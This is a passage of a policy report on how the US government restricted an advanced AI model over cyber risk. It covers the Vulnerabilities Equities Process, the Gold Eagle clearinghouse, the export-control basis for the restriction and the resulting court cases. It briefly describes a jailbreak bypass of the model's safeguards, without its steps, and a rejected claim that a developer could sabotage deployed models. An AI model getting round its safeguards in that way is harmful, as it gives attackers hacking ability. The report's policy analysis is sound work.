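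A developer can also use a rival's mistake as an excuse. If one company wrongly releases a dangerous model, that model's hacking ability becomes part of the baseline, and every later model of equal ability counts as adding no danger. Two companies that released such models on the same day could each cite the other's release to excuse its own.

The officials' fixed level avoids both problems because it doesn't rise when models improve, but it goes out of date. The British institute reported in May that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. If the doubling time were four months, the tasks would become eight times as long in a year. Most new models would soon reach a level that only one had reached in April, and eventually models that anybody can download would reach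 it too. Restricting a single hosted model would then take a tool away from defenders and leave attackers with plenty of others.

One way to keep track of the total is to compare each new model with both the tools available today and those available on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026. The fixed-date comparison would show how much more attackers could do than before, even if every recent increase had been small. Governments could use it to decide how urgently hospitals and utilities need better defences and how strong new models' safeguards must be. The comparison with today's tools is the better guide to whether withdrawing one model would prevent attacks.

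A model's danger should be measured only against tools that would remain available if the government acted. Officials who restrict one American model because of its ability can restrict its American rivals too, so an equally capable rival is a weak defence. An equally capable model whose weights are already public is a much stronger one. This baseline would also stop two companies from each using the other's model to justify releasing its own.

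In June, this approach would have justified strict demands on Fable 5's safeguards, since everyone agreed that the underlying model was exceptionally capable. It would also have justified testing Amazon's technique quickly on harder code. On the public evidence, it would not have justified withdrawing the model, because Kimi K2.7 could produce everything Amazon's researchers were known to have obtained.

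However, the public evidence may leave out the tools that matter most. A foreign intelligence service may already have better private hacking tools than a jailbroken Fable 5, while a small criminal gang may have nothing comparable. NSA officials who know what such attackers have could in good faith reach a different answer about what a model adds, but might be unable to show the developer the tools they compared it with.

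## Whether a secret government review can be trusted

Officials who can't show a developer their evidence are asking everyone to trust how they weighed it. The US government has asked for similar trust since 2010, when it adopted the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Through the VEP, federal agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a vulnerability so the company can fix it, or to keep it secret for spying, police work or military operations. An "equity" is an agency's stake in that choice.

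The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) covers software flaws, not AI models, but it provides the longest public record of a government weighing cyber dangers in secret. The NSA, which decides which AI models are too capable for an ordinary release, has always had a central part in the VEP.

### A policy that agencies hardly used

The NSA breaks into foreign computers and also helps protect American ones, so a newly found software flaw can be useful to one half of the agency and alarming to the other. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel write in *After the Flood* (2026) that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to report them to the software's maker. In February 2010, officials wrote a secret procedure for such cases. It created a review board drawn from several agencies, with the NSA's defensive branch as its secretariat.

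Few outsiders had heard of the procedure before April 2014, when researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in the software that encrypted much of the web's traffic. The flaw let anyone read fragments of a server's memory, which could contain passwords. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it. The agency denied this.

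The Office of the Director of National Intelligence responded to the report by naming the VEP and describing it as "biased toward responsibly disclosing" flaws. It added that the White House had recently "reinvigorated" the process, which suggests that the process had done little in the previous four years.

Later that month Daniel, who was then President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, published nine questions that officials ask before keeping a flaw secret, such as how much harm an enemy could do with it, how badly the government needs the intelligence and how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. He gave no figures and did not release the policy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the policy in July 2014. It received a heavily censored copy in September 2015 and a fuller one the following January, when the policy was almost six years old.

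### A purchased method and a stolen exploit

Two cases soon exposed gaps in the process. In early 2016 the FBI wanted to open an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It was in court trying to make Apple help when an outside company sold it a way to unlock the phone. Senator Dianne Feinstein later said the price was $900,000.

Apple wanted to know how the method worked, but the FBI decided not to submit it to the VEP. Amy Hess, an FBI official, said the bureau had bought the use of the method without the rights to its technical details, so it had nothing for the board to review. This may have been true, but it meant an agency could avoid review through the wording of a purchase contract.

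The other case, EternalBlue, did far more damage. It was an NSA exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. According to the Washington Post, the agency used it for more than five years. After a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a collection of the NSA's tools, the agency realised that EternalBlue might be among them and warned Microsoft. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April.

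On 12 May, ransomware called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. Britain and the United States later blamed North Korea.

Nothing published shows whether the VEP board ever considered EternalBlue. If it did, its members must have thought year after year that the intelligence was worth the risk, and they may have been right about its value. But the harm fell on hospital patients in another country. Some protection was available, because Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry struck. Disclosure helps only once people install the fix, so an earlier warning would have given hospitals more time but wouldn't have guaranteed their safety.

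### The 2017 charter

The White House published a new VEP charter in November 2017. Technology specialists had demanded more openness after the Shadow Brokers leak (Dark Reading, 2017). The Washington Times (2017) called the charter the first public explanation of how the government made these decisions, though Daniel's questions and the lawsuit had already made some of the process public.

Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, argued that the government needs to keep some software flaws secret so it can use them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017).

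Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board. Five have mainly civilian duties: the Treasury, State, Commerce, Energy and the White House budget office. The other five are Justice (including the FBI), Homeland Security, the Pentagon (including the NSA and Cyber Command), the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The White House cybersecurity coordinator, or an equivalent successor, directs the process. As secretariat, the NSA still circulates the cases and keeps the records.

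A flaw must enter the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The agency that found it starts the review.

| Stage | What the agencies do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The agency describes the flaw, lists the affected products and recommends disclosing or restricting it | As soon as practicable |
| Notice | The secretariat tells the other agencies | 1 business day |
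| Response | Any agency with a stake agrees or objects | 5 business days |
| Talks | If one objects, the agencies look for a consensus | 7 business days |
| Decision | The board seeks a consensus and votes if it can't reach one | Monthly meetings, or sooner if needed |
| Disclosure | Usually the submitting agency tells the software's maker | Within 7 business days where possible |
| Review | The board reconsiders each flaw it has kept | Every year |

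An agency that loses the vote can contest the result by notifying the secretariat. The dispute then goes to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. If nobody contests the vote, it becomes final.

The charter lists the questions the board should consider. On the defensive side, members ask how widely people use the product, how severe an attack would be, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, and whether the maker would produce a patch and users would install it. On the other side, they ask what the flaw is worth to spies, soldiers or investigators, and whether those groups could get the same results another way. They also consider how companies and foreign allies would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw.

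The charter gives no formula for combining the answers. That may be sensible given the trouble with CVSS weights, but it means two boards could follow the charter faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same flaw.

### What the charter leaves out

The charter would allow another case like the FBI's iPhone, because it accepts that confidentiality agreements with companies or foreign partners may limit what the government can disclose. An agency that wants to keep a purchased flaw undisclosed therefore has an obvious reason to sign such an agreement, and an exploit seller can offer one as a selling point.

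Several kinds of weakness are also outside the process. Agencies don't have to submit flaws discovered before 16 February 2010, when the original policy took effect. The board doesn't consider badly configured systems, misuse of a product's ordinary features, or products built without any security. Flaws reported by outside researchers or found while responding to an attack are also exempt if the plan is to disclose them quickly. This last exemption does some good because it prevents intelligence agencies from voting to keep secret a flaw that somebody reported so it could be fixed.

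Software makers, hospitals, other users and independent experts have no seat on the board. A maker isn't told that the board is discussing its product, so it can't argue that the flaw is worse than officials think. It receives a report only if the board votes to disclose. Microsoft could have told a board how many hospitals still ran old versions of Windows. There is a real reason to exclude the company, though, since it would have fixed the flaw as soon as it heard.

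The civilian departments may speak for these absent groups, but they depend on the other agencies for many of the facts. The Treasury may know that banks rely on a program but not what the NSA gains by breaking into it, so it would find it hard to contradict an NSA official who says that a flaw is irreplaceable.

Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, who had both worked on cybersecurity at the White House, proposed stronger protections in a 2016 paper for Harvard's Belfer Center. They wanted the president to put the VEP into an executive order, publish its criteria and require regular reviews of the flaws the government keeps secret. They also wanted to move the secretariat from the NSA to Homeland Security, bar agencies from signing agreements that prevent them from disclosing flaws, and give outside watchdogs, including the government's privacy board, a larger role.

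The charter adopted the published criteria and the regular reviews, but it left the secretariat with the NSA and accepted the confidentiality agreements. Officials agreed to explain the process more fully while giving up little control over it.

The charter is also only a policy, so an administration can change it without asking Congress. A 2017 bill, the PATCH Act, would have put the process into law, but Congress never passed it. In May 2018, six months after publishing the charter, the White House abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator, who had directed the VEP, so someone else on the National Security Council staff had to take over.

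### A judge who can see the files

Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, described its own equities process in November 2018. GCHQ also starts by assuming that it should disclose a flaw. A technical panel from the intelligence agencies considers each case first, and a GCHQ board takes those the panel can't resolve. The hardest cases go to a committee led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the public on cyber defence but is part of GCHQ. The foreign secretary can decide exceptional cases. GCHQ reviews the flaws it keeps at least once a year.

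On paper, the American board represents a wider range of interests. On the British board, no equivalent of the Commerce Department has a regular vote, and software makers have no seat either.

But the British process has an outside overseer, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who is required to have been a senior judge. The commissioner reviews how GCHQ runs the process and can read the secret files. The commissioner doesn't approve each decision, so a bad one can stand for months before anybody outside the agencies sees it. Still, GCHQ's staff know that someone who gains nothing from keeping a flaw secret may later read their reasons.

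The nearest American equivalent is Congress. A law passed in December 2019 requires the intelligence agencies to send it a yearly report on the VEP, with a few totals in an unclassified appendix. Members of Congress can ask hard questions, but their committees also oversee many other agencies, and it is hard to tell from totals whether any particular decision was sound.

### The government's figures

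In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. Makers had already fixed some of the others, and the agency kept the rest secret for national security reasons.

The figure is encouraging, but it leaves out almost everything needed to judge the danger. The NSA didn't reveal how many flaws it had reviewed, so the 9 percent could mean nine flaws or nine hundred. A minor bug counts as much as one that could shut down hospitals. The percentage also doesn't show how long the agency waited before disclosing a flaw. The NSA eventually told Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue after using it for five years, and an agency counting this way could list that flaw among its disclosures.

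In 2016 Healey, then at Columbia University, tried to estimate the missing total. He concluded from public evidence that the government probably kept only a handful of new flaws a year and held dozens in all, far fewer than critics feared. If he was right, the stockpile behind the NSA's percentage was not enormous, though even one flaw like EternalBlue can do a great deal of harm.

In early 2025, Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long pressed the intelligence agencies for openness, released the first public yearly total of vulnerabilities disclosed through the VEP. The government disclosed 39 in 2023. Twenty-nine were new that year, and ten had first gone through the process in earlier years.

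Those ten suggest that the annual reviews work, since the board changed its mind about flaws it had been keeping. They also mean that people used vulnerable products for some time while the government knew about the flaws. The released figures don't include how long the government waited to disclose them, how many flaws it kept in 2023 or whether attackers used any of the ten in the meantime.

Individual disclosures also show that the NSA sometimes gives up valuable flaws. In January 2020 it reported a serious flaw in the way Windows checks digital certificates, and let Microsoft credit the NSA publicly. A spy agency could have used that flaw to disguise malicious software as genuine. But the NSA can choose which disclosures to publicise.

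### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret is much safer if nobody else is likely to find it. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often someone else finds the same flaw, and their results differ by a factor of about three.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation used rare data from a private group that develops exploits, covering more than 200 flaws the group had known about between 2002 and 2016. They checked which flaws had since become public. On average a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years, and in a typical year outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the collection.

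In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android phones and OpenSSL, the software that had contained Heartbleed. They looked for flaws that two or more people had reported separately, and estimated that 15 to 20 percent of all the flaws were found by someone else within a year.

Much of the difference between the two figures comes from what each study counted. Ablon and Bogart could detect a second finder only if that person made the flaw public. Their figure is best read as a minimum, because it would miss a Chinese agency that found the same flaw and quietly used it. Herr and colleagues counted separate reports to the software's maker, which often arrive close together because many researchers are searching the same new code with similar tools, and sometimes for the same reward. For example, the Heartbleed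 flaw had been in OpenSSL for two years when Google and a Finnish company found it within about two weeks of each other.

The RAND sample probably resembles a government's collection more closely, since both contain flaws that specialists chose because they could exploit them. The difference between the rates matters when an agency keeps a flaw for years. If 5.7 percent became public every year, outsiders would expose about 25 of 100 secret flaws within five years. At 15 to 20 percent a year, someone else would find between 56 and 67 of them. Neither rate is likely to stay constant for that long, so these figures are rough.

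Neither study covers theft, which is how EternalBlue leaked. An enemy can also obtain hacking tools when they are used against it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using NSA-linked tools a year before the Shadow Brokers published them, possibly after capturing them during an NSA operation.

Both studies also predate AI models that are good at finding flaws. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates the first previously unknown vulnerability found by an AI model to 2024. Through most of 2025, reported finds numbered in the ones and tens. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500. Thousands of people using the same few models on the same code will probably find many of the same flaws, which would make old estimates of rediscovery too low.

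This strengthens the case for disclosure, because a secret flaw that others will soon find is less useful to spies and more dangerous to everyone else. It also gives the NSA a conflict of interest over AI models. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how faster discovery could leave government hackers with fewer flaws to exploit. If the public can use a powerful model to repair its software, the NSA may lose some of its ways into foreign systems. No public evidence shows that this influenced the agency in June, and the agency had other reasons to worry about Mythos. But an agency with something to lose from a model's defensive use shouldn't be the only judge of how dangerous the model is.

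The number of flaws is also a practical problem. Healey and Daniel argue that the government must change how it decides which flaws to keep secret, because it will have many more to consider. If agencies submitted 500 a year to a board that met monthly, each meeting would have to cover about 42. Members would either approve the submitting agencies' recommendations without much thought or fall behind.

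### Gold Eagle

On 14 July the administration launched Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse that Trump's June order had called for. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it is part of the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA. Its purpose is almost the opposite of the VEP's. Companies and agencies send it flaws, often found with AI, so it can check them, remove duplicates and help get the most dangerous ones fixed first.

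The White House (2026) said in its launch statement that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving reports. But the initiative can't order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that officials hadn't specified which agency would run it day to day or how they would protect sensitive data.

A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported more details of how the system was meant to work. Reports arrive through VINCE, a platform run by CERT/CC, the centre whose researchers had criticised CVSS. Software sorts and ranks them before they go to CERT/CC's staff, who may coordinate a fix with the product's maker. Katie Moussouris warned that the centre had too few analysts for such a large programme, so reports could wait for weeks or months. In a post for Luta Security, she argued that a clearinghouse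 needs the capacity to process what it takes in.

Delay is dangerous because a central list of unpatched flaws is extremely attractive to thieves. Moussouris asked why anyone would hack more than a thousand separate projects when they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". The risk is hard to dismiss because the NSA failed to protect its own collection. Alex Stamos thinks the government doesn't need to step in at all, because private companies are coordinating well and Congress already gave CISA the job of warning the public.

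Other specialists saw some value in it. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thinks the government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and how to respond. Officials often know which industries criminals and foreign spies are targeting, so they can advise a water company or a volunteer programmer on which of 50 patches to install first.

### Whether AI-found flaws enter the VEP

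GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* points out that the clearinghouse will succeed only if companies trust it enough to share the flaws they find. A bank that finds a flaw in its payment software may hesitate to report it if the NSA might keep it secret for its own use.

The existing rules offer some reassurance. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, flaws reported to the agency under the programme don't go to the VEP for a decision because the charter exempts them. If a maker doesn't respond, CISA may publish the flaw 45 days after first trying to contact them, even without a patch. ITPro's *CISA launches security bug reporting program* describes a similar promise in a CISA directive about flaws in the government's own systems.

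But CISA wrote these rules before Gold Eagle existed, and the clearinghouse belongs to the Treasury. The order that created it doesn't mention the VEP, and neither does the launch statement. The answer therefore seems to depend on who finds the flaw:

- If the bank finds it with an AI model and reports it so that the maker can fix it quickly, the charter's exemption should apply.
- If a government team finds it with the same model, it is newly discovered and not publicly known, so the team should submit it to the VEP.

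The order complicates this because it directs the clearinghouse to discover vulnerabilities as well as collect them. It also required the Treasury to consult the NSA when setting up the clearinghouse. Officials could treat a flaw found by a government scan under Gold Eagle either as an agency's discovery or as a report meant for quick repair.

The exemption prevents the board from voting to keep the bank's flaw secret, but CISA's published wording doesn't stop an intelligence agency that hears of the flaw from using it before the patch is ready. Nothing public suggests that this has happened, but the Treasury could remove most of the doubt by promising that nobody will use Gold Eagle's reports for attacks or send them to the VEP.

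The exemption is for flaws that somebody plans to disclose quickly, so it may not cover the still-secret weaknesses that AI companies found in current cryptography. If it doesn't, the government may have to decide whether to repair them or use them, which is the choice the VEP was made for.

### From flaws to models

An administration that wanted a VEP for AI models could copy its published list of questions, its review board and its annual review, though the review would need to be more frequent. In June, agencies had no published list of questions to answer before restricting Fable 5. A board would have brought out their disagreements sooner, and the Commerce Department might have had to explain to the other agencies why the bypass justified a shutdown. An annual review would be too slow for AI because other models can catch up in months, but a monthly one could lift restrictions that no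 longer protect anybody.

The VEP's timetable would be too slow for an emergency. If agencies had submitted Amazon's bypass on Friday 12 June and used all the time allowed for notice, responses and talks, the case could have reached the board as late as 2 July, when Fable 5 was already back online.

The choice is also different. When Microsoft patched the flaw behind EternalBlue, the exploit stopped working on every computer that installed the patch, and nobody lost a feature they needed. A developer can't remove a model's general ability to find flaws without also taking it away from defenders. A jailbreak is closer to an ordinary flaw. Anthropic could block Amazon's technique with a filter, but Fable 5's underlying ability remained the same. A board for AI models would therefore have to decide who may use an ability and under what safeguards, and keep revising those decisions.

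The VEP's main justification for secrecy doesn't apply here either. Officials keep a flaw from the software's maker because they could no longer exploit it once the maker fixed it. In June, officials wanted Anthropic to fix the bypass, and showing the company their evidence would have helped it do so. If that evidence would have exposed an intelligence source, they could still have described the technique without revealing who told them about it.

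British-style oversight is easier to adapt. A judge with access to secret files could check whether the NSA had evidence of Chinese access to Mythos, or had compared Fable 5 with the tools attackers already use. The developer would still not see the evidence, but it would no longer have to rely only on the word of the officials who restricted its model.

Neither country's process gives a company a way to dispute a decision. The VEP settles disagreements between agencies, and only an agency can contest the board's vote. This is tolerable when the board is deciding whether to send Microsoft a bug report, since Microsoft can keep selling Windows either way. But a developer that has to withdraw a model loses its product, and no board member would be responsible for arguing its side. The Commerce Department signed the order in June, though it might seem the natural choice to represent the developer.

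## What a developer can challenge in court today

A company that can't contest a decision inside the government can still sue. If Anthropic had sued over the June letter, a judge would probably have first asked whether Lutnick had the power to send it, which lawyers still dispute, and might never have considered how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic negotiated instead, and one of its customers sued. But Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts over another security decision, and those cases are the best evidence of what judges will do for an AI developer.

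### The legal basis for the letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for exports it could previously make without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department fairly regularly sends such letters to American companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment. The department keeps the letters private, and a public rule often follows.

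The June letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. It lets BIS demand a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will support military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

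This rule's wording therefore probably explains press reports that Lutnick feared Chinese or Russian military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he didn't say which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. He didn't mention cybersecurity either, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Anthropic could not have learned from the letter alone that a jailbreak was the problem.

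Lutnick did not have to give public reasons. The BIS rule requires only a "specific notice" to the company, and the Act frees the department from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and invite comments. Anthropic also had little chance of getting a licence, because BIS reviews applications under this rule with a presumption that it will refuse them.

The letter applied to foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to them as an export. For example, an engineer in Texas who shows controlled chip designs to a visiting Canadian colleague has exported them to Canada under the rule. The rule doesn't count lawful permanent residents as foreigners.

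### Whether access is an export

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the government had "at least a facially plausible legal framework", even though he had filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. But he wrote this a day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to infer its legal basis.

He thought the answer depended on what the government was trying to control. Export law fits a model's weights best, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the bypass.

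The government's second argument is based on what the model writes. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled. If Fable 5 gave a foreign customer instructions for building such a tool, its answer might count as an export, though answers on unrelated subjects would not. To justify banning all foreign access, officials would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was the technical point in dispute.

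The government's weakest argument is that any use of the model is an export. A customer sends a prompt over the internet and gets text back, without seeing the weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review post cites a 2016 BIS rule under which "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release of it. Mayer Brown notes that BIS also told companies, in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter.

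Commerce could reply that a foreign company with access to a model can ask it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the Harvard Law Review post compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing ordinary software a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make giving access to a chatbot one.

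In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill is only modest evidence of that, and weaker than the three BIS opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

The letter's geographical reach is another problem. The military-intelligence rule covers particular countries, but Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign person in the world, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Officials could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer might sign up from London under a false name. But a rule written for a short list of hostile intelligence services is still an odd basis for cutting off British hospitals.

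Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was "so badly drafted" that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. Judging by the published arguments, Commerce had good grounds for controlling the weights but poor grounds for cutting off ordinary users.

### What the Act takes away

Companies that sue a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court strike down a decision that is arbitrary, breaks required procedures or goes beyond the law. But a section of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, exempts most decisions under the export control act from the APA, including its provisions on judicial review. For those decisions, a judge couldn't apply the APA's usual test of whether the Commerce Department had considered the evidence and reached a reasonable conclusion.

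The exemption is older than the current Act. The National Academies noted that a 1979 export law also exempted the Commerce Department from APA review, and that no other major export-control law did.

A developer can still argue that officials violated the Constitution, such as by punishing the company for its opinions or taking away its business without a fair hearing. Courts are reluctant to read a law as barring such claims unless it does so very clearly. The developer can also argue that officials acted beyond any power Congress gave them. This argument rarely succeeds because a judge normally has to find that the agency plainly overstepped its powers, not just that its reading of the law is debatable.

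Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, made the second kind of claim. It had built its platform on Fable 5, and on 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company argued the order went beyond what the export control act and other laws allow.

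Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and the court doesn't appear to have ruled in the case since. Courts generally don't decide disputes that have ended, but Legion could argue that this one continues because Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls.

A company can also appeal inside the department. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* gives it 45 days to ask the Under Secretary who runs the bureau to reconsider. The Under Secretary must answer in writing with reasons, so Anthropic might have used an appeal to get the explanation the letter lacked. But the restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it, and the only deadline for a decision is "a reasonable time". Anthropic would also have been asking the Under Secretary to review a letter signed by his boss.

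If a case reaches a judge, the government may submit classified evidence without showing it to the company. The judge can check that evidence, much as Britain's commissioner can check GCHQ's files. But judges aren't hacking specialists, and the people best able to find a mistake in the evidence may work for the company that can't see it. Officials may still have to show the company their unclassified evidence, as a federal appeals court held in 2014 in a case brought by Ralls, a Chinese-owned company.

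### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that the letter's restrictions had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter, according to S&P Global (2026).

Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they understood section 4817 to require before the Commerce Department controls an emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler's answer may be right for letters under the military-intelligence rule, but it doesn't clearly settle their question, because Lutnick had also cited section 4817.

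Kessler also denied that the order was "based on a phone call", though he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a congresswoman asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he replied that such work was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards, but CAISI's own assessment isn't public. If a court could have reviewed the order under the APA, a judge could have asked for the assessment and checked whether it came before the letter.

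Kessler told the committee that the episode had shown other developers that BIS could restrict a model if its developer ignored the voluntary process in the June executive order. A developer deciding whether to take part therefore has to consider a power that it would struggle to challenge quickly.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon cases arose from the dispute over military use of Claude. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court on 9 March.

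| | California | Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court (the D.C. Circuit), three judges |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on sabotage of national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Emergency request | Granted on 26 March, after 17 days | Refused on 8 April, after 30 days |
| Main ruling | 27 August, after 171 days: Anthropic won most of its claims | 25 September, after 200 days: Anthropic lost 2-1 |

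Lin examined the government's technical argument in some detail in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The whole case for the designation rested on a four-page memo that officials wrote after President Trump and Hegseth had publicly announced the ban. In it, they warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic provided undisputed evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has its own copy. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

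Officials also acted as if they didn't fear sabotage. Days before the ban, Hegseth threatened to invoke a law that could force Anthropic to supply its models. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice, the memo's author emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The government later began working with Anthropic on Mythos.

Lin ruled that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process before acting. She also found the section 3252 designation arbitrary and contrary to that law, and the Pentagon admitted procedural errors. Anthropic lost its claim that officials had acted beyond their constitutional powers.

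The appeals court in Washington was much more deferential. In April, its judges refused to suspend the other designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the order.

In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They considered it Hegseth's responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the two judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson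 dissented.

The different laws explain part of the disagreement, but the judges also differed over how closely to examine an official's fears. Lin checked whether the record supported the specific claim that Anthropic could sabotage its models. The appeals majority left much more of that judgement to Hegseth. As a result, Anthropic's victory in California didn't remove the exclusion that the other court upheld.

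On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

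### What carries over to the June dispute

Several of Anthropic's victories in California depended on the APA, which it couldn't have used against the June letter. It could still have brought constitutional claims, but those would have been harder to win.

To show retaliation, Anthropic could have pointed to Hegseth, who celebrated the June order and wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon was right to expel the company. But Hegseth hadn't signed this order. Officials also had Amazon's report, and within two weeks they asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. A judge could have concluded that they would have restricted Fable 5 even if they had liked Anthropic.

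The claim about fair process might have gone better. Lin found no urgency that excused the Pentagon from hearing Anthropic first. In June, officials could argue that a working bypass left no time for a hearing, and a judge might have accepted that for a few days. Eighteen days of restrictions without a written explanation would have been much harder to justify.

Another judge would find it difficult to make a technical finding like Lin's. She didn't have to choose between rival experts, because the government had backed away from its claim about secret access. In a case about Fable 5, Anthropic would have presented its retests and Katie Moussouris's review, while the government might have offered classified evidence that neither Anthropic nor Moussouris could rebut. Many judges would then defer to the officials.

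### Too slow for the first order

The June controls lasted 18 days, and the fastest ruling in the Pentagon cases took 17. If Anthropic had sued on Monday 15 June and won emergency relief just as quickly, the judge would have ruled on 2 July, the day after Fable 5 returned. A judge can sometimes issue a temporary order within days, but doing so here would have meant overruling a national security decision on very little evidence.

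The full rulings took about six months. Other developers had released several stronger models by then, so even a complete victory would have come too late to restore the sales and customers Anthropic lost in June. But if a court held that chatbot access isn't an export, BIS would need another legal basis before sending a letter that cut off another developer's customers.

But that protection might not last. Congress could pass the Remote Access Security Act. Mayer Brown also notes that BIS could publish a control, based on technical thresholds, that applied to every developer. Companies would then at least know in advance which abilities worried the government.

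### The suit over the testing framework

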